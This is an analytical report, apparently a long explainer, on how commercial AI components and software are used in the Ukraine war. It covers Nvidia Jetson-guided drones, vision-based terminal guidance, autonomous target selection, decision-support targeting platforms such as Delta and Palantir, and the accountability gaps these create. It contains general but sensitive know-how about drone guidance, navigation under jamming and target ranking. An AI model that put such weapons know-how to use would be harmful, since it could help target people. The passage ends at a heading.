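# Off-the-shelf commercial AI in the Ukraine war and the gaps in military accountability

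## Commercial AI at the front and the checks it is supposed to pass

Off-the-shelf commercial AI is any hardware, software or service containing artificial intelligence that is sold or released for general use and that a military adopts with little or no redesign. The Russian and Ukrainian armies both use it in their war. Engineers fit small civilian computers into attack drones, developers build on vision software that anyone can download, and Ukrainian military staffs use data tools from American companies.

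Ukrainian authorities decided that private firms develop technology much faster and better than the state can, according to *Understanding the Military AI Ecosystem of Ukraine*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that covers events to October 2024. They therefore focused on adopting commercial products quickly. The alternative is developmental procurement, where the military leads the research and design or shares in it, as described in *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026). A military learns a good deal about a weapon by helping to develop it. If it buys a finished product instead, it has to get that knowledge from somewhere else or do without it.

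### Three kinds of product

Components are the general-purpose parts, and the best documented is the Jetson Orin, a small computer that the American chip company Nvidia makes for robots and cameras, with versions from $249. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that Ukrainian investigators have linked it to four families of Russian weapon: two types of attack drone, an upgraded Shahed long-range drone and a cruise missile. The software equivalents are open-source vision models, which are already trained to pick out objects in images. Ukrainian engineers build on them to save time and money, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*.

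A guidance module is a small computer with a camera and software, added to a drone so that the drone can steer itself for part of its flight. One recent example is AURA AI, which the Estonian-Ukrainian company DOD Solution makes and the Ukrainian firm TAF Industries fits to its Kolibri drones, according to the makers' announcement in UA.News' *Ukrainian Kolibri FPV drones have been equipped with an artificial intelligence module*. AURA AI is a borderline case of off-the-shelf AI, because DOD Solution designed the computer itself and did not intend it for civilians, but a military unit can choose the module from a catalogue and fly with it.

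Platforms and services are larger software products that people use through a screen, often with the data stored on someone else's servers. Palantir's analytical tools and Microsoft's cloud storage reached Ukraine as foreign assistance. Facial recognition services are also in this category. The user submits a photograph, and the service returns likely matches from a large collection of faces. Software of this kind is called a decision-support system when it sorts data and proposes targets or actions for a person to decide on. Delta, the Ukrainian army's main battlefield map, does a similar job but is not an off-the-shelf commercial product, because volunteers built it for the army from 2016 and handed it to the defence ministry in 2023.

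The sorting matters for accountability mainly because suppliers differ in how involved they stay with their products after the sale. Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that it cannot track its products after selling them. Makers of drones and modules often work nearby, and CSIS describes company engineers in workshops near the front who watch their systems in combat and rework them. The supplier of a cloud platform may never fully hand it over. Goussac and Boulanin describe "AI as a service", in which the customer pays for continuous updates as well as the product.

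### From imports to domestic production on foreign parts

Russia's war on Ukraine began in 2014, and for the first eight years both sides flew reconnaissance drones without AI. Ukrainian soldiers usually had to buy their own, including Chinese camera drones of the kind wedding photographers use.

After the full-scale invasion of February 2022, Ukraine bought and repurposed commercial products and took donations from abroad. *Ukraine Cuts Chinese Drone Dependence, But Critical Gaps Remain*, by the journalist Matthew Fulco, reports that Ukrainian drone makers relied almost entirely on Chinese components that year. The government then set out to build a domestic industry. It raised the profit it allowed drone manufacturers from 1% to 25%, and in 2023 it set up Brave1, a state body that funds military start-ups and later opened an online market for military units. By early 2025, the Ukrainian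 official Oleksandr Bornyakov claimed in remarks published by dev.ua that Ukrainian manufacturers accounted for 90% of such technological developments.

That figure counts developers and doesn't show where their parts come from. China directly supplied almost 90% of the drone parts that Ukraine imported in early 2024, but only 28% of those it imported between January and August 2026, according to customs data in ABC News' *The not-so-secret vulnerability in Ukraine's drone arsenal?* (2026), an Associated Press report from Kyiv. The real fall is probably smaller, since many parts recorded as Polish or Czech were very likely made in China. A dozen manufacturers told the reporter that the chips and thermal sensors needed for machine vision still come largely from China. An executive at TAF Industries estimated that switching entirely to Western suppliers would raise costs by up to 60% and cut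 output by a similar amount. He has an interest in cheap parts, but his estimate is consistent with the European Commission's finding, based on evidence from Kyiv, that Ukrainian and European makers could not deliver enough drones in time. In April 2026 the Commission therefore let Ukraine spend an EU loan on drones with more than 35% of their value in parts from outside the approved countries (CNA's *China’s grip on drone components complicates Europe’s defence self-reliance*).

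Russia gets its foreign parts through middlemen. According to Ukrainian authorities cited in The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, about 60% of the foreign components in Russian weapons come through China. The V2U, a Russian attack drone with a Jetson Orin on a Chinese circuit board, has been in combat since February 2025. Russia is believed to have begun AI-guided test flights of the Molniya, a cheap mass-produced drone, in May 2026. The American analyst Rob Lee, quoted in UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026), said that Russian forces now send AI-equipped drones against Zaporizhzhia and Kyiv, and that the drones' automatic target recognition still makes many errors.

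### What the official totals leave open

*Smart weapons*, an August 2026 statement by the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, reports that Ukrainian units use more than 70 systems with AI or computer vision to strike targets, more than 200 companies produce AI-equipped drones, and 46 AI products are on sale at Brave1 Market.

These numbers are imprecise. *Smart Weapons* (2026), from the army's news service ArmyInform, puts the number of companies at "around 200". LB.ua's *Ukrainian Defence Forces use more than 70 AI and computer vision systems* (2026) says more than 200 firms have such drones "in their product lines", which a firm could truthfully claim after selling very few. The ministry had already given the same two totals on 18 April, according to Myronyshena's *Ukraine builds AI-driven defense ecosystem as over 200 companies develop drone technologies*. Either nothing changed in four months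 or, more likely, "more than 70" is a minimum that nobody has updated.

The ministry does not list the 70 systems. Myronyshena reported uses ranging from drone targeting and automated gun positions to battlefield data analysis, so a "system" may be a module on thousands of drones or a piece of software at headquarters. The number of drones with AI aboard is missing, as are error rates, the share of products that began as civilian ones, and any mention of legal review. Mykhailo Fedorov, the former defence minister, has said that drones make 95% of battlefield strikes (Thomas (2026), in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*), but that figure covers all drones, with or without AI. The ministry says it aims to put AI and computer vision on every drone at the front, which implies that some still lack them. In April 2026 Danylo Tsvok, who runs the ministry's AI centre, told the Associated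 Press that a tightly networked, AI-supported front line could be three to five years away.

The ministry also states that a human operator makes the final decision on each target. This describes terminal guidance, in which a person chooses the target and the drone steers itself over the last stretch. In autonomous targeting, onboard software selects the final target and no person confirms it. According to Tom's Hardware, Fedorov told the *New York Times* that Ukraine had recently tested its own fully autonomous system against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea. The ministry's statement therefore seems to describe normal practice and omit exceptions.

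### The chain of checks

Armed forces normally keep a weapon accountable through a sequence of checks.

1. Purchase settles what the military needs, which product meets the need, and what the supplier must deliver and prove.
2. Testing produces assurance, meaning evidence that the system is lawful, safe and reliable for a stated purpose.
3. Legal review establishes whether forces can lawfully use a new weapon, means or method of warfare, as Article 36 of Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions requires.
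4. Informed command puts the decision to use the system with someone who understands it well enough to obey international humanitarian law, which requires commanders to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions.
5. Control over changes ensures that the system in use next month is still the one that people tested and reviewed.
6. Investigation finds out, after harm, what happened and who must answer for it.

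Each check relies on earlier ones, so skipping an early check weakens the later ones, even if the people doing them are diligent. Lawyers cannot judge a weapon's accuracy without test results, and commanders depend on the limits that lawyers and testers set. An investigator who cannot establish which software version a drone was running may never be able to explain why it turned towards the wrong building.

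The purchasing sequence also developed around hardware. Goussac and Boulanin cite the F-35 fighter, which planners conceived in the mid-1990s and which first arrived in 2011. Representatives of Palantir and the arms company Anduril told a British parliamentary committee that AI firms measure product timelines in weeks or months. Both companies sell to defence ministries and want them to buy faster, but few people would dispute the contrast. A standard purchase has six phases: assessing the operational need, specifying the technical requirements, inviting offers, evaluating and selecting, managing the contract and delivery, and reviewing the result. With an off-the-shelf product, the supplier has made the technical choices before the military considers buying it. The military can still refuse the product, but the phase in which officials would have written down acceptable error rates is shorter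 or missing.

### Accountability gaps

An accountability gap is a point at which no single person or office has the duty, the information and the power to check a system or answer for its effects. There is still a gap if these are split among different people or offices.

An accountability gap can exist even when everyone involved has some of the knowledge, power or legal duty needed to prevent harm. Suppose a brigade buys a guidance module and the maker later updates its software. The maker knows what changed and could withdraw the update, but the contract does not require it to test the module again. The brigade's commander has a legal duty to take precautions and can ground the drones, but does not know that the module now confuses vans with armoured vehicles. The ministry's lawyers would have reviewed the change if anyone had told them about it.

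The remedy depends on whether a duty, information or power is missing. A missing duty calls for a rule or a contract clause, missing information calls for records and test reports, and missing power calls for a right to refuse an update or switch a system off. Of the three, duties are the least safe to assume in Ukraine, where the Ministry of Digital Transformation has said that it does not intend to propose any regulation of AI in defence. The general law of armed conflict still applies, but it was not written to deal with software updates.

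Philosophers make a narrower claim about machines that act on their own, usually under the name "responsibility gap". They argue that if neither the programmer nor the commander could foresee or control what the machine did, nobody can fairly blame either of them, and blaming the machine makes no sense. That problem would remain even if every check in the chain worked perfectly. An accountability gap can exist without any autonomy, for example when a unit flies a drone under full manual control but keeps no records, and nobody has the job of asking for them. Gulsanna Mamediieva (2025), in *Military AI*, asks whether the operator, the developer or the government is responsible when an AI-driven system harms civilians, a question that could apply to either gap. She also observes that people often call a system "autonomous" when it only follows pre-programmed steps, so the responsibility gap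 covers fewer weapons than the label would suggest.

### Where the evidence comes from

Official statements are the most plentiful source, but governments at war choose what to release, and officials may know less than they appear to. In October 2026 Yuriy Cherevashenko, deputy commander of Ukraine's Air Force, told a parliamentary commission that the scale of Russian AI use was difficult to assess accurately (Interfax-Ukraine's *Russians use AI to plan attacks on cities*). His evidence for AI in Russian strike planning was the rhythm of long attacks on Odesa, which he thought would be extremely difficult to manage without it. This is an expert's guess, and a large, well-drilled planning staff might produce the same rhythm.

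Suppliers know their products best, but they also gain most from praising them. The announcement of AURA AI mentions successful combat testing with two brigades but doesn't give the number of flights, hits or failures. A Ukrainian manufacturer makes the much larger claim that ten of its quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut about two years ago, set to destroy whatever they encountered, and killed two Russian soldiers. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) repeats this claim from *New Scientist* with the caveat "if true".

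Interviews cover matters that governments keep secret, but readers can rarely verify what was said. Officials told CSIS that AI plays an important role in Ukraine's long-range drone strikes, while the government has not disclosed everything AI does in them. Goussac and Boulanin relied in part on a closed workshop. People who agree to talk also tend to have a programme to defend.

Wreckage is harder to exaggerate. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that computers recovered from Russian drones were its own, although the admission was against its interest. The modules were not encrypted, so Ukrainian specialists could read the stored terrain images and the list of object types that the software was trained to attack. But this shows only what a drone could do. The conclusion that the drones flew without a pilot rested partly on the absence of control antennas, and the specialists belong to one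 of the warring parties. Russian engineers could also start encrypting the modules at any time.

Press investigations can check these sources against one another, as the *New York Times* did for a strike that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. But reporters still depend on the military for access to wreckage and crews, and details change when other outlets retell the story. Tom's Hardware wrote that investigators had recovered Nvidia computers from the attack itself, whereas The Insider wrote that they had found them in the wreckage of other Russian drones.

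## How civilian computers and vision software guide attack drones

A guidance module keeps a drone pointed at its target much as a good camera keeps a moving subject in focus. The software finds an object and follows it from one frame to the next. Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine*, an October 2025 survey of the technology, makes the same comparison and adds that this is "not exactly a technological revolution". Some of the developers came from the camera trade. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who founded the Ukrainian module maker The Fourth Law, previously sold cameras that let people watch their pets and throw them treats, according to NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*. The American company Skydio, which has shipped about 1,000 reconnaissance drones to Ukraine, first wrote its tracking software for consumer drones that followed athletes.

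### From camera image to steering

CSIS breaks target recognition into detection, classification and tracking. Detection means scanning each video frame for anything that might matter. Classification gives each detected object the most likely label from a list the developers chose in advance, such as vehicle, person or structure. Tracking updates the object's position in every new frame, often 30 or more a second, and estimates where it will go next. Most of this software relies on neural networks, programs that learn to recognise things from many labelled examples instead of following written rules.

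Next, a person or the software locks onto one tracked object as the target. From then on, another program converts the target's position in the image into flight commands. In The Fourth Law's module, one algorithm follows the target, another controls the flight, and a neural network keeps updating the target's outline as it moves.

The software can fail at each step. It may miss an object, mislabel it, or switch from the right vehicle to the one beside it. Simple trackers follow a patch of pixels, so they can lose a truck when it drives into the shade and those pixels change. Azhnyuk told the Kyiv Independent that his newer software recognises the target itself, so it can keep tracking it through shadows and treelines.

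Better tracking makes the steering more dependable, but it doesn't improve the choice of target. Once the pilot locks on to an object, the module steers the drone toward it, and no later step checks whether it is a lawful target. If the pilot has locked on to a civilian object, such as a farmer's truck, a better tracker makes the drone more likely to hit it.

### Finding the way without satellites

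Before terminal guidance can begin, a long-range drone has to reach the right area, often while jamming blocks satellite navigation. Some drones carry stored satellite and terrain images, which the onboard computer compares with the ground below to work out the drone's position. Ukrainian military intelligence thinks that Russia's V2U drone also navigates by matching images. According to Defence Blog's *Ukraine finds NVIDIA, Sony parts in Russian AI-powered drone*, it inferred this partly from the V2U having only one satellite navigation module. Planners give Ukrainian long-range drones routes that usually have more than 1,000 points to avoid Russian air defences, according to CSIS.

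Navigating by images is separate from choosing a target. A drone could navigate by images for hundreds of kilometres and then dive at a point a person picked the day before. Fire Point, a Ukrainian maker of long-range drones, uses map comparison for a final correction near the target. Its chief executive, Iryna Terekh, says in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* that a human should still make the final decision.

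Navigation failures can affect target selection. In a test in western Ukraine, light rain blurred the camera of a small attack drone, the D4, and sent it off course for about 20 minutes before it recovered and found the practice target, according to the Kyiv Independent. If a drone that selects its own targets got lost this way, it would search for them in the wrong place. An expert told UNN that this is a reason to keep an operator, because a drone that flies 200 km alone could end up threatening civilians or friendly troops.

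### Where a person decides

In the most common design, the operator picks the target and the drone finishes the flight. NPR's reporter watched a test of The Fourth Law's Lupynis-10-TFL-1, a first-person-view (FPV) drone, which a pilot flies by watching video from its camera. The pilot steered towards a car that an employee was driving, selected it on his screen, and let go of the control stick once a red flash confirmed the lock. The drone then flew itself to the car. In combat, the drone's guidance module takes over for the last 500 metres.

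Software from the Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics divides the work in the same way. The company had sold more than 15,000 copies to drone makers by 2024, according to Hunder's Reuters report, *Ukraine rolls out dozens of AI systems to help its drones*. The American-German company Auterion supplies Skynode kits, which turn manually flown drones into computer-guided ones that can follow a moving target from almost 1 km away. In July 2025 it announced that it would send about 33,000 kits to Ukraine under a $50 million Pentagon contract. The Vietnamese outlet VietTimes relayed these details from the *Financial Times*. The contract works out at roughly $1,500 per kit, compared with the $50 to $100 that CSIS gives for The Fourth Law's module.

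In this design a person makes the decision when the drone locks onto its target, some time before the explosion. The V2U cruises at 60 km/h, according to Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone*. At that speed a drone takes 30 seconds to cover 500 metres and a minute to cover 1 km, long enough for a soldier to surrender or for a passer-by to reach the vehicle. Pilots using VGI-9, another widely used Ukrainian system, can still make small corrections after the lock if the radio link survives, but they can't intervene if jamming has cut it.

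In a second design, the software proposes targets and the pilot confirms one. The AURA AI module draws rectangles around possible targets, sorts vehicles by class, and attacks only after the pilot gives the command. A product manager at TAF Industries told UA.News that it highlights targets the pilot might otherwise miss. The pilot still makes the final decision, but the software has already directed the pilot's attention. A tired pilot with a poor picture may look only inside the rectangles, and a wrong label could then do more harm than no label. The makers could show how serious this problem is by publishing how often pilots reject the software's suggestions.

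The software can also select a target without a person. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the *New York Times* investigation in Zaporizhzhia, explains how Ukrainian experts think Russia's newest Molniya drones do this. People program the drone to fly to a place such as a petrol station. As it gets close, the software looks for a type of object it has learned to recognise, such as a propane tank, and aims at that. People choose only the place and the type of object, and they do so before launch, without seeing who is there.

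Manufacturers can move a product from one design to another mostly by changing its software. In 2025 The Fourth Law was already testing automatic target selection on cheap hardware and planned to add this feature to the guidance it was selling. An inspector therefore can't tell from the onboard computer alone whether a person or the software selects the target.

### One computer, several weapons

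Both sides use Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a civilian computer. The Orin NX, one of the stronger versions, can perform up to 157 trillion simple operations per second by Nvidia's most favourable measure, and a German shop sells it for €685. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson chip found in Russian cruise missile, Ukraine claims* explains that the Jetson could recognise objects in the camera image and pass the result to a separate flight computer. The German-founded company Quantum Systems puts the Jetson Orin in the Vector reconnaissance drones it supplies to Ukraine.

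Investigators have found it in four Russian weapons: the Molniya, the V2U, the MS001 (the upgraded Shahed) and the S-71M cruise missile. Russia used the same product line earlier in the Lancet-3, an older attack drone. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Russian Lancet-3 Kamikaze Drone Filled with Foreign Parts* identified a Jetson module in the drone and concluded that the module let it seek and track objects by itself.

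The evidence of what the computer does is strongest for the Molniya, because Ukrainian specialists could read the stored images and code. The V2U also has a modem with a Ukrainian SIM card, so a pilot could fly it over the mobile network. For the S-71M, Ukrainian military intelligence said only that its computer "may indicate" the use of AI, as quoted in ArmyInform's *Nvidia Jetson Microcomputer Found in Russia’s New Monokhrom Missile* (2026).

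Ukrainian sources disagree about what the MS001 can do. In TechSpot's report, a Ukrainian officer named Klochkov calls it "a digital predator" that identifies targets and selects the most important ones. UAS Vision's *Russia’s New AI Shahed‑136 Drone Uses NVIDIA Jetson Orin AI Processor* quotes a more modest assessment, that the computer only guides the drone in its final approach, like the seeker head of a missile. The chip is powerful enough to do either. Since neither the software nor a record of the flight is available, the modest assessment is safer because it assumes only what many cheaper modules already do.

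### Why jamming pushes the operator out

Jammers broadcast radio noise that drowns out the signal between drone and pilot. Russian troops place portable ones around valuable equipment, where they block signals within about 200–300 metres, and larger stations cover much wider areas. Hills and buildings also interrupt the signal, and Ukrainian jamming often disrupts Ukraine's own drones. A pilot who locks on to a target from 500 metres away can let the drone cross a 300-metre jamming zone without a link.

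If the jamming reaches further, the pilot has to lock on from further away, where a vehicle may be only a few dots on the screen. At some distance the pilot can no longer tell what it is. The army must then either give up the attack or let software choose the target once the drone gets close enough to see it. The enemy can also detect a working radio link. UNN reports that Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, has said AI could make Russian strike drones harder for Ukrainian electronic intelligence to notice.

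The order in which the technology spread fits this explanation. AI guidance became common on short-range FPV drones in 2025 and on longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026, according to the military newsletter Trench Art. A drone's link to its pilot becomes harder to protect as the drone flies further away.

Jamming doesn't always force this choice, however. Some drones trail a fibre-optic cable many kilometres long, which can't be jammed and lets the pilot see and steer until impact. StrategyPage's *Winning* (2026) estimates that 32% of Ukraine's drones and 24% of Russia's are of this type. Even if these figures are only roughly right, armies keep human control on a large scale where a cable can reach. The pressure to give up that control is strongest beyond the cable's range.

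Azhnyuk also told NPR that machines decide in microseconds while human control can take minutes, hours or days, so a country that refuses to use AI for decisions will lose to one that does. His companies would profit if Ukraine agreed. His argument is persuasive for shooting down a fast drone that swerves to escape, but much less so for attacking a parked truck, where a delay of a few seconds for human attention would make little difference.

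### What a small computer can recognise

A drone under jamming can use only the computer it carries, not a data centre, so Ukrainian developers train small models on small sets of images. CSIS reports that this works well for narrow tasks and lets developers retrain the models quickly when the enemy changes its camouflage. They build on free vision models, including YOLOv8. The images come mostly from cheap analogue cameras.

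Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, told the Kyiv Independent in October 2025 that such software can distinguish a tank from a human, but that nobody had solved the problem of distinguishing a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, "or even a soldier and a civilian". Better cameras and chips would help the software tell tanks from humans, but they would help less with telling these groups of people apart, because a civilian and a soldier out of uniform may look the same in any picture.

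Ukraine's ZIR module can identify civilian cars and minivans as well as infantry, tanks and artillery. There are legitimate reasons to include civilian vehicles, since soldiers drive them and a system that can recognise a minivan may be better at avoiding one. But the label describes only appearance, and under international humanitarian law, whether a vehicle is a lawful target depends on what it is doing and who is in it. The label cannot distinguish a minivan full of ammunition, which can be a lawful target, from one full of evacuees. A pilot who has watched the road for ten minutes may be able to tell them apart.

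Deception makes recognition harder still. Both armies set up inflatable tanks and false artillery positions. In Zaporizhzhia, defenders have propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse Russian image recognition, according to Tom's Hardware.

These limits matter most for drones that select targets on their own. If a person has already picked the target, the computer only has to track it, which even a $70 module can do. Andriy Chulyk, co-founder of the Ukrainian guidance company Sine Engineering, told the Kyiv Independent that his firm was not pursuing full autonomy, and pointed out that Tesla had spent ten years on self-driving without producing a car people could trust. Limited hardware has therefore held back full autonomy, but it is a weak safeguard because an army that tolerates more mistakes can field the same hardware sooner.

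### How often AI-guided drones hit

Piloted drones often miss. In July 2024 a Ukrainian official told Reuters that most FPV units hit their targets 30–50% of the time and that new pilots' hit rates could be as low as 10%. The official predicted a rate of around 80% with AI (Hunder). In 2025 CSIS reported that a similar improvement had already happened, with success rates rising from around 10–20% to around 70–80% and units often needing one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine.

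If every drone has the same chance of hitting, the average number needed for one hit is 1 divided by that chance. At a hit rate of 10% a unit uses 10 drones per hit, at 40% it uses 2.5, and at 80% it uses 1.25. CSIS's eight or nine drones correspond to a hit rate of about 11–13%, close to the official's figure for beginners. For an ordinary unit at 40%, AI guidance would halve the number of drones needed, which is still a large saving but much smaller than the one in the headline comparison.

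The 80% figure also deserves some caution. It first appeared as an official's prediction. CSIS relied on interviews with the Ukrainian military and manufacturers. Azhnyuk has cited a rise from 20% to 80%, but this was a preliminary result from one brigade that used his products. These may be three separate observations, or people in a small industry may be repeating one another.

The best measured result from 2026 comes from a September trial by the defence ministry and Brave1. Each drone had to fly 2 km, lock on to a moving target from more than 500 metres and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Teams had up to three attempts and needed two hits. Six of the seven companies passed and received a purchase recommendation, the news agency RBC-Ukraine reported. The target was a lightly armoured vehicle, according to Defense Daily's *Ukrainian AI-Enabled Drone Strikes Have Jumped 10-Fold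 This Year, MoD Says*.

With only three attempts per company, the trial gives a buyer little information about any one module. A module that hits 40% of the time would still pass about 35% of the time, and one that hits 80% of the time would fail about 10% of the time. The group result is more informative, because if all seven modules hit only half the time, six or more would pass in only about 6% of such trials. The modules as a group therefore probably hit more than half the time in these conditions, but the result may not hold in places unlike the test site.

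Combat data is plentiful but crude. Ukraine recorded 819,737 video-confirmed drone hits in 2025, according to Military Times' *Ukraine says more than 80% of enemy targets now destroyed by drones* (2026). The Australian Army Research Centre says Ukraine used more than 200,000 drones a month that year, or at least 2.4 million. That gives at most 34 confirmed hits per 100 drones, which is near the lower end of what the official told Reuters. The comparison is rough because some drones never attack anything, others drop several bombs and return, and cameras miss some hits. The figure also includes drones with and without AI, so it doesn't measure the effect of AI guidance.

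The ministry and Brave1 say that AI-guided strikes rose tenfold in 2026. Without a starting number, we can't tell how many strikes that represents, and the figure measures how often units use the technology, not how well it works. Hit rates also change as the enemy adapts. Fire Point's long-range FP-1 surprised Russian air defences in late 2024, but Aviation Week's *Fire Point Sees Signs FP-1 Success Rate Improving* (2026) reports that its success rate then went into "a long and steep decline" before showing signs of recovery.

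### What a hit rate leaves out

A hit rate is the share of drones that hit what they aim at. If a unit launches 100 drones and 80 hit the vehicles they had locked on to, the hit rate is 80%, even if 20 of those vehicles belonged to civilians.

Better steering can increase the number of wrongful strikes. Suppose 5% of all locks are on the wrong object. At a hit rate of 40%, 100 drones strike two wrong objects, and at 80% they strike four. The unit could avoid this increase by launching half as many drones for the same military result, but an army short of firepower is more likely to launch the same number to hit more targets. Only better identification reduces the 5% error rate, and none of the published hit rates measures that error.

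Somebody would have to record what each drone struck, which is hardest where AI guidance is most useful. Dmytro Vovchuk, chief operating officer of NORDA Dynamics, told Reuters that heavy jamming around valuable targets sometimes prevented visual confirmation of strikes. He said the company's software had definitely destroyed three tanks and hit many logistics targets. By then the company had delivered more than 10,000 copies of it.

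Ukraine's database of confirmed hits wouldn't necessarily fill the gap. Units earn points for hits under a bonus system, so they have little reason to upload footage of their mistakes. A drone that misses its target can also kill, as the one in Zaporizhzhia did when it struck a wall on its way to something else.

### How autonomous the drones in use are

In 2025 CSIS wrote that autonomy was "not yet present on the battlefield" in Ukraine. In August 2026 Ukrainian investigators said that Russian drones had been choosing their own targets since May. These accounts differ partly because the situation changed and partly because they define autonomy differently.

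A CSIS study defines autonomy as the ability to accomplish goals with little or no supervision in complex and unpredictable environments. It also quotes the US Department of Defense's less demanding definition of an autonomous weapon system, which requires only that the system can select and engage targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. A drone that flies to a petrol station and dives at the first propane tank it recognises would meet the Pentagon's definition but not CSIS's.

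This also explains why experts who agree on the facts about the Molniya can describe it so differently. Vadim Kushnikov, a drone expert in Kharkiv, called it a preprogrammed tool that had learned to follow certain objects, according to Digi24's *În câțiva ani, vom trăi ca în filmul Terminatorul*, a Romanian summary of the *New York Times* investigation. Bondar called the recovered Nvidia module the "best evidence" that Russia is experimenting with autonomous AI. Both can be right, but the narrower definition is more useful for accountability because it identifies the moment when no person is choosing, however simple the software.

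Besides the missing antennas, investigators point out that the group of about six drones that attacked on 6 July transmitted no radio signals. This is good evidence that nobody was steering them. It doesn't prove that the software chose among several objects, because a drone could also fly silently towards one particular tank whose picture an operator had stored. The code would show whether it did. Meduza notes that the *New York Times* article shows the wreckage of two other drones, not the one that killed the three civilians. The investigators' account is the most likely one, but it would be much stronger if an independent specialist examined the code.

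Ukrainian officials benefit from presenting Russian drones as killer robots, while Ukrainian companies benefit from assuring visitors that humans select the target, as The Fourth Law's head of testing told NPR. Bondar suspects that marketing also drives much of the talk about AI in Ukrainian drones. Former minister Fedorov's admission of the Ukrainian tests in Crimea is more credible because it neither accuses Russia nor offers reassurance about human control. He also said that Ukrainian quadcopters had killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024. This partly supports the manufacturer's account of Bakhmut, although he may have been describing the same event.

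According to Meduza, machine vision had until then been used at scale only after an operator had chosen the target. The Hornet, an attack drone with a range of more than 200 km, is the hardest case to reconcile with this account. A defence source told Janes (2026) that Ukraine used more than 10,000 Hornets against targets inside Russia in three months, and that most of these strikes relied on AI guidance and targeting. This could mean that the software chose the targets, or that it followed targets an operator had marked. If the software chose them, autonomous targeting is already routine on the Ukrainian side.

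## How commercial software finds targets and identifies people

Software at headquarters increasingly helps to decide where to send a drone before its camera locks on to a target. *Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon* (Méheut and Konovalova, 2026), a New York Times report from command posts on the eastern front, describes one such decision. Software framed objects in live drone video in green for Russian equipment, blue for Ukrainian forces and orange where it was hard to tell them apart. Then a red frame appeared around a Russian soldier sprinting along a tree line. A duty officer entered the soldier's coordinates into Delta, the army's battlefield map, which showed a marker to every unit in the area. Within minutes, three attack drones were in the air. When the first missed, the officer passed the location and a video of the attack to drone teams from two other units.

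### From scattered reports to a list of targets

That officer needed only one video feed, but a data-analysis platform combines many kinds of sources. Palantir's software takes in drone footage, satellite images, open-source data and reports from people on the ground, according to Bergengruen (2024), in *How Tech Giants Turned Ukraine Into an AI War Lab*. It also uses radar that can penetrate clouds and thermal images that can reveal artillery fire. One Palantir tool, MetaConstellation, supplies commercial data such as satellite images, and the platform adds classified information from Ukraine and its allies. Delta also draws on radio intercepts.

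Each report has a place, a time and a description, so the software can map them all and work out which ones probably describe the same object. Tyre tracks in a satellite image, an intercepted call and a villager's photograph can together point to a gun hidden in a wood, even though each may mean little alone. A Ukrainian unit told the New York Times that Delta had exposed a concealed Russian artillery crew by combining scattered sightings.

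The next step is to rank the targets. Older decision-support systems follow fixed rules, while newer ones learn from data, according to *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024). A simple ranking might multiply a target's military value by the chance that it is still there and the chance of hitting it. A howitzer worth 10 points, with a 50% chance of still being there and a 60% chance of being hit, would score 3. A truck worth 4 points, with a 90% chance of each, would score 3.24 and rank first. Neither score would account for nearby civilians unless somebody added them to the formula. A learned ranking can weigh far more factors, with weights learned from past data instead of set by an officer.

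Finally, the software passes the result to a person. Palantir's models calculate which options would be most effective and present them to officers. In Delta, staff can use the Target Hub module to create a target, assign it to a unit and share the data on the map, according to Militarnyi's *DELTA System Scalable to All Levels of Command*. The person can reject a target, but can consider only those shown on the screen.

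### Where errors enter

A marker on the map shows where an object was when someone reported it. An officer in Ukraine's Khartiia Corps told the New York Times that artillery once needed at least 20 minutes to open fire after a unit reported an enemy position, and now needs three to five. A truck driving at 30 km/h travels 10 km in 20 minutes and 2.5 km in five. Faster software reduces errors from stale data, which is a good reason to use it, but it can't correct a report that was wrong from the start, and it leaves less time for someone to notice the mistake.

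Evidence looks stronger than it is when several reports come from the same source. Suppose analysts think there is a 20% chance that a barn hides a tank, and that a report of a tank is four times as likely if the tank is there as if it isn't. One report raises the chance to 50%, two independent reports raise it to 80%, and three raise it to 94%. If all three reports repeat the same Telegram post, the correct figure is still 50%.

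Delta offers some protection against this. Each object on its map comes with an image and details of its source, so a user can contact whoever reported it, according to CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?*. This works better for a soldier's report than for an anonymous post. Military personnel enter more than 600,000 enemy objects a month, too many for staff to contact every source.

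An enemy can plant information too. President Zelenskyy has said that Russia manipulates information from Delta so that Ukraine's partners see Russian advances that have not happened (Euromaidan Press' *Moscow blinds “eyes” of Ukraine’s partners with phantom advances*). He has a motive to dispute maps that show his army retreating, but any system that accepts information from so many people runs this risk. When the military headquarters deployed Delta in 2022, even vetted bystanders could share sightings through it, The Japan Times (2022) reported. Public posts can also mislead without anyone lying. In *Private Tech Companies, the State, and the New Character of War*, a Carnegie Endowment article, Bienvenue, Kelton and colleagues (2025) point out that emotion shapes what people post, while the software treats the posts as objective data. People in a frightened town may post more reports of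 Russian troops than people in a calm town with just as many troops nearby.

Ranking targets by a single score can then hide all of these problems. A learned model finds patterns without identifying their causes. If units have often struck vans on a certain road, it may rank the next van there highly, whatever that van is carrying. Incentives can also distort the data. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence gives reconnaissance units points for reporting targets more than 20 km beyond the front, and more if someone confirms a hit. This encourages useful work but also rewards units for reporting doubtful objects. An officer who asks why one target outranks another may get no answer beyond the score, because even the developers may be unable to explain how the model ranked them.

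### Palantir's work and Palantir's word

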